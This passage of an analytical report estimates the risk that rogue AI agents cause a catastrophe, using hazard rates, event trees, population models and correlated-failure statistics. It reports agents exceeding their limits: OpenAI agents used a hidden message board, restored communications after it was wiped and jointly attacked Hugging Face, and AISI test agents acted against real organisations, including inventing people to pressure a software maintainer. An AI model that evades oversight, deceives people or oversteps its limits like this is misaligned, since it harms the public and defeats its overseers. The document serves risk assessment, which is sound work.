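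Ord later changed his mind. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained in February 2026. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*, for how the failure rate changes over time. With T as the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success at a task of length *t* is:

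chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI agents were around 0.6. At that value, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at a ten-hour task has about a 6% chance at a 100-hour task, about 65 times the chance under the constant rate.

Zhao objects that such curves cannot show that the risk of failure falls within any single task. Suppose that some tasks are harder than others but each has a constant failure rate. Agents mostly fail early on the hard tasks, and the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, so the combined failure rate appears to fall. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. For five strong models in one of METR's data releases, these runs were evidence against a constant or falling rate within a task, under assumptions that Zhao could not check. In a later release,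 the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

For a plan whose difficulty nobody knows, the combined curve may still give the better estimate of the average chance of success. But that average would cover some plans that are fairly easy for the agent and others that are close to impossible, and repeating an impossible one would achieve nothing. In either case, the curve is based on tasks that take hours, so applying it to plans that take months means extrapolating far beyond the data.

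### A trial of hands-on laboratory work

Computer tests leave out the physical steps. The best evidence on those steps comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus in a laboratory. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked.

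The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant. In the AI group, 53 people succeeded at one of the tasks, growing cells, but only four of them also completed the other two. An estimator who assumed the other tasks were as hard as growing cells would have greatly overestimated the chance of completing all three.

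The AI group did better on smaller measures, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked and growing cells successfully about six days sooner. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, its success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

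A moderate benefit could still matter over a long chain of steps. If AI help multiplied the chance of success at each of five independent steps by 1.4, the chance of passing all five would rise more than fivefold. But the researchers' own model estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the three core tasks together, so the benefits may not multiply in this way.

The true value of *p* could be higher or lower than 5.2%. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and no reason to hide, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real attempt would lack these advantages, which lowers *p*. But eight weeks is a short time for a beginner, and the AI models of late 2026 are much stronger than those the participants used. A rogue agent might also find trained people to do the work, and it could direct them step by step. The participants had to work out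 what to ask, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

The trial also tested the judgement of a group of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. They had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The prediction for the AI group was about five times too high, even though it covered a chain of only three tasks, in a setting the researchers controlled and with rules written in advance. Predictions about a secret plan with 20 steps are unlikely to be more accurate, and they could be too high or too low.

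### The case against event trees

The sensitivity of event trees helps to explain why published estimates for nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. Downes and Hobbs object that event trees lack data, fix the order of the steps, and treat all attackers alike. Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult, was based in a wealthy country with working security services, while al-Qaeda operated across borders, sometimes in fragmented states. A single set of probabilities can't describe both groups. The same would be true of two rogue AI populations if one had a strong model and little money and the other had a weak model and plenty of money.

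Their most serious objection is that an event tree requires, as an input, the probability that the attacker takes each route. A sensible attacker chooses a route by comparing the chances of success on all of them, so an analyst can't estimate that probability without first working out the chances of success that the tree is supposed to provide. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, made this criticism in a 2008 report on the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment. In a passage quoted by Downes and Hobbs, it said that the probabilities of adversaries' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters."

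Suppose, for example, that there are two routes, with a 10% and an 8% chance of success, and experts think that attackers are equally likely to take either. Then *p* is 9%. If a new defence cuts the first route's chance to 1%, the tree's estimate of *p* halves to 4.5%. But an attacker who knows the chances would switch from the first route to the second, so for that attacker *p* falls only from 10% to 8%.

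This objection is strong, but the estimator can partly get round it by assuming that the attacker always picks the best route, and recalculating the choice whenever the defences change. For an attempt that commits to one route, this gives an upper limit on *p*, provided that the chances for each route are right. The limit probably overstates the risk from agents that misjudge their options, as those that METR studied in early 2026 often did. If an agent can abandon a failed route and start another within the same attempt, the limit becomes the sum of the chances over all the routes. There is no similar fix for routes that the estimator hasn't thought of.

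The usual defence of event trees is that they make an estimator's assumptions explicit, and even Downes and Hobbs accept them for that use. They quote a 2002 paper on terrorist threats by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, who used fictitious numbers and said their work was valuable mainly as a framework for reasoning. When an estimator lists 20 steps with a chance for each, instead of saying only that the danger is tiny, critics can examine the steps and ask Allison's question of whether all 20 belong there.

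That is a good argument for drawing the tree, but it doesn't make the final product accurate. A precise-looking *p* can hide how many guesses went into it, so a careful estimator would report a range for *p*, probably spanning several factors of ten, and say which steps account for most of its width.

Downes and Hobbs suggest asking groups of experts instead of one, and using the tree mainly to divide the problem into parts suited to different methods. For AI agents, researchers can already measure success on long digital tasks directly, and they have begun to measure laboratory work. They still rely almost entirely on judgement to estimate how often agents could obtain materials, recruit people and stay hidden while doing so, which are the steps that allow the fewest retries.

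## Counting the attempts

Bunn could base his 0.6 attempts a year partly on known attempts by terrorist groups. There is no such record for rogue AI agents, so *n* has to come from assumptions. Critics can examine these more easily if the estimator splits *n* into four factors:

n = population size × share of agents inclined to attack × attempts per inclined agent per year × years

Suppose there are 10,000 rogue agents, 1% of them are inclined to attack, and each of those makes one attempt every two years. That gives 100 inclined agents and 50 attempts a year, or 500 over ten years. If each attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds in those ten years is about 0.5%.

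Even the population size is a guess. In January 2026, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) put the number of true "free agents" at zero. These are AI systems that choose their own goals with little oversight. If the estimates of the population, the inclined share and the yearly rate are each typically off by a factor of ten, in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of more than 50.

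The inclined share needs particular care because copies of one model probably have similar motives. A share of 1% could mean that one agent in a hundred is inclined to attack, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them are. Both average 50 attempts a year, but with a *p* of one in 10,000, the first gives a ten-year risk of 4.9% and the second gives just under 1%. In the second case, there is a 99% chance of no attempts and a 1% chance of 50,000 over the ten years, which would almost certainly include a success.

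Putting an average *n* into the formula overstates the risk whenever *n* is uncertain. Calculating the cumulative probability for each plausible *n* and then averaging the results avoids this.

### Populations that grow, shrink or recover

A real population wouldn't stay at 10,000. The simplest way to allow for this is to count agent-years, where one agent running for one year is one agent-year. In the example, every 200 agent-years produce one attempt. The table applies that rate to populations that all start at 10,000 and last ten years, with a *p* of one in 100,000:

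| Population | Attempts | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 500 | 0.5% |
| Doubles every year | 74,000 | 52% |
| Halves every year | 72 | 0.07% |
| Doubles every year, but defenders remove half at each year's end | 720 | 0.7% |
| Doubles every year, but defenders remove 90% at each year's end | 90 | 0.09% |

When the population doubles every year, half the attempts in a ten-year period come in the tenth year. A ten-year estimate that assumes this growth therefore depends mostly on whether the growth would continue to the end, when about ten million agents would be looking for computers to run on.

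Periodic removal works only if it outpaces regrowth. A population that doubles every year shrinks only if defenders remove more than half of it every year. If the population can regrow quickly up to some limit, even large removals barely reduce the number of attempts. For example, if defenders delete 90% of the 10,000 agents once a year but the survivors restore the full number within a month, the number of attempts falls by only about 5%.

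In the one real example of a quick recovery, agents restored their communications, not their numbers. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they had been using a hidden message board inside OpenAI's systems. Researchers dealing with a server outage wiped it without knowing it existed. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agents found another way to communicate within two days. But they still had OpenAI's computers to run on, while a rogue population would have to find replacements itself.

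### How large a population could get

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examines what might limit the number of rogue AI agents. In its scenario, agents obtain a model's weights, earn money, for example through online fraud, and pay for computers to run more copies. They spread the copies across many hidden sites, so the authorities struggle to shut them all down. METR saw no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, meaning enough agents to do the work of that many people.

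METR did not predict that this would happen. The scenario would require agents that are far more capable than those of 2024 and that aim to multiply. Although no barrier is decisive, several smaller ones, such as fraud checks and wary hosting companies, might together keep the population small.

Later work has removed much of the doubt about the copying step. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a server and install a working copy of an AI model on it. The best open-weight model they tested, which could run on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. Among the leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded 81% of the time. Both Claude models installed an open-weight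 model because they had no access to their own weights. In one demonstration, an open-weight model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

However, the targets were easy. Each had a single known type of flaw and no active defences, and the agents were told where to find the flaw. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with enough computing power to run the model. Their experiment also didn't require the agents to earn money or hide for long, and there are reasons to doubt that agents could do either. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to make any money in the spring of 2026, and METR found that agents inside AI companies were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering.

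According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped self-replication from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up a model's release.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models the growth of a population of AI agents the way ecologists model animal populations. The population grows only if it gains agents faster than it loses them. If agents work separately, this depends on how capable each one is. Suppose the population loses 10% of its agents in each round of attempts to expand, and each success adds one agent. The population then grows only if each agent has more than a 10% chance of success, however many agents there are.

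If the agents pool their work, a larger group has a better chance of success, so a small group may die out while a large group of identical agents grows. In one illustration, a group needs a 20% chance of success to grow. A group of 16 has a 10% chance, and the chance reaches 20% at about 463 agents. This threshold depends heavily on how much cooperation helps. It rises to about 13,400 agents with half the assumed benefit and falls to 86 with double the benefit.

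Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near such a threshold. They assume that computers never become scarce and that a larger population is no easier to detect, and both assumptions favour growth. But if they are roughly right about cooperation, a steady 10,000 agents is an unlikely middle case, and an estimator should average over a future in which the population dies out and one in which it becomes very large. Defenders could also end a population by pushing it below the threshold, without finding every agent.

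### Many cheap attempts or a few costly ones

Choosing *n* also determines how much work can go into each attempt. If a hundred inclined agents together make 50 attempts a year, they can put two agent-years of work into each, so *p* has to be the chance that an attempt of that size succeeds. An estimate that takes *n* from small attempts and *p* from a large one counts the same computing power several times.

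Splitting a fixed amount of effort across more attempts raises the cumulative risk only if each attempt's chance of success, *p*, falls less than proportionally with the effort put into it. Suppose the agents could make one attempt with a 1% chance of success or divide the same effort among ten. Ten attempts at 0.5% each give a cumulative probability of 4.9%. At 0.1% each they give about 1%, the same as the single attempt, and at 0.01% each they give only 0.1%.

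Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, derive the exact rule for independent attempts. With a large enough budget, it is best to spend all of it on the type of attempt with the highest −ln(1 − *p*) / *c*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *c* is how much of the budget it uses. For small *p*, this is approximately *p* / *c*.

In a test on 216 competitive programming problems, with up to $2 to spend on each, asking a model for many separate answers solved more problems for the same money than one long run by an agent that could test and debug its code. It also outperformed three agents that each had a third of the budget. But these problems can be solved in a single answer, so the result is weak evidence about plans with many steps.

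When a plan has many steps, agents tend to do better by concentrating their budget on one attempt, because a small loss at each step compounds. A 20-step attempt with a 90% chance of success at each step has a *p* of 12%. If the agents split the same effort equally between two attempts, their chance of at least one success is unchanged when the chance per step falls to about 87%, and lower if it falls further. With only five steps, the chance per step could fall to about 82% before splitting reduced their chance of at least one success.

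An attempt with too little effort behind it may achieve nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed amount of computing power among separate tries helped only once each try had enough to make progress, and that newer models generally gained less from the division. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also supports concentrating effort, since it found that letting a model reason at length on long tasks beat taking a majority vote among many shorter answers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the right answer must be the most common one to win a vote, whereas an attacker needs only one success.

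Extra effort can also go into running agents as a team. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), an agent's average score on one task rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Doubling the agent time was worthwhile only if it added about 3.4 points, so two separate six-hour runs were a better use of the time. A team of two agents working for six hours gained 5.4 points, which beat both alternatives.

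Sub-frontier agents face this trade-off with a smaller budget. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) describes a small-model agent that succeeded in about one in ten attempts against a system built for hacking practice. That rate would disqualify a human paid by the hour, but it matters much less for software that costs almost nothing to run again. This argument works for single digital steps but not for a complete attempt, which also includes physical steps that are expensive to repeat.

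Agents with little computing power would therefore probably do better to pool it. If the 100 inclined agents in the example put 200 agent-years into each attempt instead of two, they could make one attempt every two years instead of 100 attempts in the same period. Pooling would raise the total risk if it made each attempt more than about 100 times as likely to succeed. If two agent-years are below the minimum for a serious attempt, the 50 attempts a year add almost nothing to the risk, even though they amount to 500 per decade.

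### When a thousand copies make one attempt

Two efforts are separate attempts if one could still succeed after the other had failed. A thousand copies working on one plan count as one attempt, because they would all fail together if the police seized their materials or the idea was wrong. If the plan has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the risk is 0.01%. Counting each copy as a separate attempt would raise the estimate to 9.5%.

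Agents that start out working independently may later join forces. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard cyber test. About 1,200 of them found one another on the secret message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. Roughly 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. An estimator who counted agents at the start would have expected tens of thousands of separate efforts, but these 700 worked together on one attack.

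Population counts don't give the number of attempts either, because they serve other purposes. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and its subagents as one unit if they act as one system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) defines an AI instance as a fixed amount of computing power, so one large model counts as several instances. The second definition is convenient for dividing up a budget, since starting more copies on the same computers doesn't increase the number of instances. But under either definition, many units can work together on one attempt or a single unit can make several in a row.

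Some cases are less clear, such as when two groups follow the same plan in different countries with their own materials. These are separate attempts, because arresting one group's helpers wouldn't stop the other. But they aren't independent, because a flaw in the plan would make both fail.

### Unauthorised actions in tests

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is one possible source of real data on how often agents attack. It covers 122 runs of a cyber test on seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

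The rate varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in the same run out of 35. The remaining 44 runs, on five other models, produced none. The 8.2% average therefore applies to this mix of models, not to AI agents in general.

Using the 8.2% as the inclined share would be a serious mistake, because those agents took unauthorised actions to solve the task AISI had set them, and none was trying to kill anyone. They also weren't rogue in the strict sense, since AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. With 10,000 agents and each inclined one making an attempt every two years, using 8.2% would give about 410 attempts a year instead of 50.

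The conditions also made such actions more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI couldn't tell how far the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

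AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, so they also weren't separate events. An agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The incident is useful evidence that a blocked agent may keep looking for another route and deceive people along the way, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents would attempt mass killing.

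### Sotos's model of many actors who could end civilisation

A model built for a much larger question uses the same arithmetic. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. He suggests that biotechnology eventually gives many individuals the power to end the civilisation they live in. If *E* actors have that power and each uses it with probability *P* in any year, the chance that the civilisation survives for *y* years is:

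chance of survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The chance falls to one half after about 0.7/(*EP*) years. With a million actors and a one-in-a-billion chance per actor per year, that takes about 700 years. Sotos notes that intelligent machines could count towards *E*.

He counted the people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 to get a rough idea of how large *E* might become. He found more than 1.5 million names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on at least five articles. The count covers people with relevant experience, not people who could destroy civilisation, and he says that far fewer engineer organisms. He has no comparable data for *P*.

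Sotos assumes that the technology never fails once someone uses it, so the only uncertainty is whether an actor tries, whereas for Mueller it was whether an attempt works. For the model to cover rogue agents, *P* has to be the number of attempts per agent per year multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds. In this section's example, that is 0.005 × 1/100,000, or one in 20 million. With 10,000 agents, the risk would take about 1,400 years to reach 50%, but only 20 years to reach 1%. Sotos recommends planning around thresholds as low as 1% because *E* and *P* could rise quickly.

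Growth in the number of actors shortens these times. If a constant *E* gives an even chance of surviving 600 years, growth of 1% a year reduces that to about 195 years. Sotos leaves growth out of his main model because, over long periods, it leads to absurdly large populations.

He also argues that his results are a best case, because allowing *P* to vary around its average would lower the chance of survival. This holds if some actors are more dangerous than others and the average across them is known, but not if the uncertainty is about a single *P* that applies to everyone. For example, if *EPy* is 1, the chance of survival is 37%. If *P* is instead equally likely to be zero or twice as high, its average is unchanged, but the chance of survival rises to 57%.

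## Correcting for failures that share a cause

Copies of one AI model share its blind spots, so if the model is wrong about a fact the plan depends on, every copy's attempt fails there. The copies may word their plans differently, because models pick their words partly at random, but this doesn't correct the mistake. Shared defences also make attempts fail together. If a supplier's checks stop one copy's order, they will probably stop the next copy's order too.

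Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure in the Significance Determination Process* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it as the failure of several redundant components because of a shared cause, such as a common design, manufacturer or environment. NRC analysts look for groups of components that are alike in these respects, because the NRC expects them to fail together. Copies of one model with the same goal and the same opponents would belong in one group.

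Common causes make a reactor accident more likely than the formula for independent failures gives, because they can disable the backup along with the original. But when attackers need only one success, common causes make a catastrophe less likely than the formula gives.

### A ceiling on the risk

The simplest correction assumes that the agents' approach either can work or can't. Its *workability*, *q*, is the probability that it can. If it can, each attempt succeeds independently with probability *w*. If it can't, every attempt fails. The average chance per attempt, *p*, is then q × w, and:

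cumulative probability = q × [1 − (1 − w)^n]

The part in brackets can't exceed one, so the cumulative probability can't exceed *q*, however many attempts the agents make.

If the probability of success per attempt, *p*, averages 0.001 and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63%. But the same average could come from a 10% chance that *p* is 0.01 for every attempt and a 90% chance that it is zero. At least one success is then almost certain if *p* is 0.01 and impossible if it is zero, so the overall chance is about 10%.

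| Attempts | Independent, p = 0.001 | 10% chance that p = 0.01, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10% |

The correction is negligible with ten attempts. It becomes important after more than about 1/w attempts (a hundred here), when a workable approach would probably have succeeded.

Software engineers use an equivalent formula to set a lower bound on the chance of survival. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) used it in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software that must not fail catastrophically in the lifetime of a whole fleet, which may make hundreds of millions of flights. Nobody can test that many flights in advance. But if inspection justifies 99% confidence that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance of surviving any number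 of flights is at least 99%. Likewise, if we are 99% confident that an attack plan is unworkable, the chance that it causes a catastrophe is at most 1%, however many times agents try it.

They also suggest putting a number on such confidence by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had passed the same checks would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. To estimate *q*, specialists could similarly be asked how many of 100 plans that looked as promising as this one would turn out to be possible for agents with these abilities. The answer would still be a judgement, but it is easier to argue about than a bare probability.

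The cumulative risk is capped at *q* only if the chance of success in the "unworkable" case is exactly zero. Suppose that chance is really one in 100,000 per attempt. A thousand attempts then give a risk of about 11% instead of 10%, but a million make success practically certain. An estimator who relies on *q* for a very large population therefore needs a reason to believe the approach is impossible rather than merely very hard.

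### An unknown chance that all attempts share

Most plans fall somewhere between sound and hopeless, and the beta-binomial model allows for this. It treats *p* as a single unknown number that applies to every attempt, and describes the uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from zero to one. Given the true value of *p*, the attempts are independent.

Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set the curve's shape. The average value of *p* is a/(a + b), and the correlation between the results of any two attempts is 1/(a + b + 1). The chance that all *n* attempts fail is:

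b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the chance that an attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. The factors rise gradually because each failure makes a low value of *p* more plausible. When *a* is small and *b* is large, the product is close to (b/(b + n))^a.

With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 99.9, the average *p* is again 0.001, and the correlation is about 1%. For a thousand attempts, the approximation gives (99.9/1,099.9)^0.1, or 0.79, so the cumulative probability is about 21% instead of 63%.

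A correlation of 1% sounds too small to do that. But in this example, learning that one attempt had succeeded would raise the estimated chance for another from 0.1% to about 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. Successes bunch together in the futures where *p* is high, which leaves most futures with none. The table shows the effect of other correlations when the average *p* is 0.001 and there are a thousand attempts:

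| Correlation between attempts | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |

Multiplying the correlation by the number of attempts gives a useful check on the formula for independent attempts. The formula is good enough if the product is well below one, but badly overstates the risk if it is well above one.

Under the beta-binomial model, the cumulative risk has no ceiling below 100%, because the model assumes *p* is never exactly zero. In the 21% example, the risk would be 37% after ten thousand attempts and 60% after a million. An estimator who thinks the approach may be impossible can combine the two corrections by fitting the beta distribution only to the case where the approach is workable and multiplying the result by *q*.

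### Why the mean and the median both mislead

This arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the uncertainty. Reliability engineers have long used the beta distribution to represent a lack of knowledge. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how Littlewood and Wright used one in 1997 for a program's unknown failure rate, to predict how the program would handle future demands. An error in the estimate of *p* affects every attempt, so it acts like a shared cause.

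Suppose an estimator thinks *p* is equally likely to be one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million. For a thousand attempts, those values give risks of almost 100%, 9.5% and 0.1%, which average 37%. An estimator who instead averaged the three values of *p* and put the result into the formula would get 97%, and one who used the middle value would get 9.5%.

The mean of *p* overstates the risk because the cumulative probability can't go above 100%. Once *p* is high enough to make success nearly certain, a higher value adds almost nothing to the risk but still raises the mean. The median usually understates the risk when the uncertainty is wide, because it doesn't reflect how much higher *p* is in the bad case. In the beta example, the median *p* is about one in 170,000, and using it would give a risk of 0.6% instead of 21%. The median can also overstate the risk. With a million attempts,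 the middle of the three values makes success practically certain, while the correct average is 88%.

The remedy is to average the cumulative probabilities instead of the values of *p*, as with an uncertain number of attempts. This is necessary only for uncertainty that all the attempts share, because high and low values of *p* largely cancel out when many unrelated groups of attempts each have their own.

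A fair objection to quoting the 37% is that the risk isn't 37% in any of the three cases. It is near 100% in one, near 10% in another and near zero in the third, and the 37% reflects the estimator's uncertainty about which case is true. Better evidence would move the estimate towards one of the three figures. Someone choosing between policies needs the average, but should also see the figures behind it, particularly if research could easily rule one of them out.

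### Programs that failed together

The classic evidence that separate efforts fail for the same reasons comes from programming. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

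*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

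Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then caused wrong answers in borderline cases.

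Separating the programmers didn't prevent common faults. Those that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved versions from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave the misconceptions that many people share. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

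*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. The study gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On the million main tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to the students who took part.

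Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The task was to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake recurred across tools and languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

Even so, a majority vote of three programs failed on an average of 131 tests, compared with 387 for a single program. Several attempts whose failures share causes still give an attacker a better chance of success than one attempt, but a smaller chance than the formula for independent attempts suggests.

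### Correlated errors among language models

Researchers have also measured how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary multiple-choice questions (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*). On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

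Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. A tempting wrong option can by itself produce some of this agreement, so *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) treats raw agreement as partly a property of the question. This shared cause still matters, because an attacker can benefit from an input that misleads every model.

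The share of problems that every model fails is a more direct measure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, so switching between these models would not have helped with those 17. The share of problems that none of these models can solve could be lower than 5.2%, because some official answers may be wrong and a model that failed a problem once might solve it on another try.

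How often all the models failed together depended heavily on the type of task. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, there were none that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of such questions, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79. With four options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, even if only by luck. A plan to cause a catastrophe has no list of options, so the open-ended results are the better guide.

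Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of the mathematics problems, less than half the true figure. In the two examples above, the 10% chance of a workable approach and the beta distribution both have an average *p* of 0.001 and a correlation of about 1%. But the first gives a risk of 10% after either a thousand or a million attempts, while the second gives 21% after a thousand and 60% after a million. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to judge how likely it is that nothing the agents try will work, as well as the correlation.

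Copies of a single model share more errors than different models do. On one set of hard questions, Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of repeated answers from one model, and 0.42 between those of different models of similar accuracy. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Using a different model for one agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing that model from a different company made no further difference. The figures from this experiment exaggerate how alike the models are, because the second agent could inherit mistakes from the first one's work.

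Putting a correlation like 0.80 straight into the beta-binomial model would be wrong. With an average *p* of 0.001, it would cut the risk from a thousand attempts to about 0.3%, but the measured correlations come from tasks on which models often succeed, and nobody knows whether they carry over to attempts that almost always fail. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence when failures are extremely rare, because there are too few events to count. Rare successes create the same problem. The evidence makes full independence between copies implausible, but it doesn't justify a precise correction, so an estimator should try correlations from well below 1% to well above it.

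### Why extra tries pay off slowly

Tests in which a model tries the same problems repeatedly show how a shared, uneven *p* affects the total. If attempts are independent, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after *k* tries shrinks exponentially. But earlier researchers had found that success across a whole set of problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries brings a similar proportional gain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines this discrepancy.

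Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in 128 mathematics problems. Each problem taken alone followed the exponential curve, but the problems differed greatly in difficulty. The model solved the easy ones within a few tries, and after that the average depended on the few it almost never solved. The researchers proved that the average follows a power law when the distribution of success chances has a particular shape near zero, as a beta distribution does. With a beta distribution, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* tries shrinks in proportion to k^(−a), where *a* is the distribution's first parameter.

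In the example with *a* at 0.1, the chance that no attempt succeeds therefore falls by only about a fifth when a large number of attempts is multiplied by ten. It is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 50% after 100,000. If *p* were known to be 0.001, that chance would be negligible after 10,000 attempts.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used the beta-binomial model to forecast success over many tries from a small sample. When checked against 10,000 real tries per problem, its forecasts were much more accurate than those from the usual method of extending a trend line. Over very many tries, the overall success rate depended almost entirely on the hardest problems, so it was essential to distinguish a tiny chance of success from a slightly larger one, but almost useless to distinguish 25% from 75%.

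With few attempts, the risk comes mainly from the possibility that *p* is unexpectedly high. With very many, that possibility has already been counted in full, and the remaining question is whether the pessimistic view of the agents' abilities means a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt or no chance at all. The forecasts by Kazdan and colleagues can't settle this question, because their statistical model assumes that every problem has some chance of being solved. It also assumes that an AI model doesn't learn between tries.

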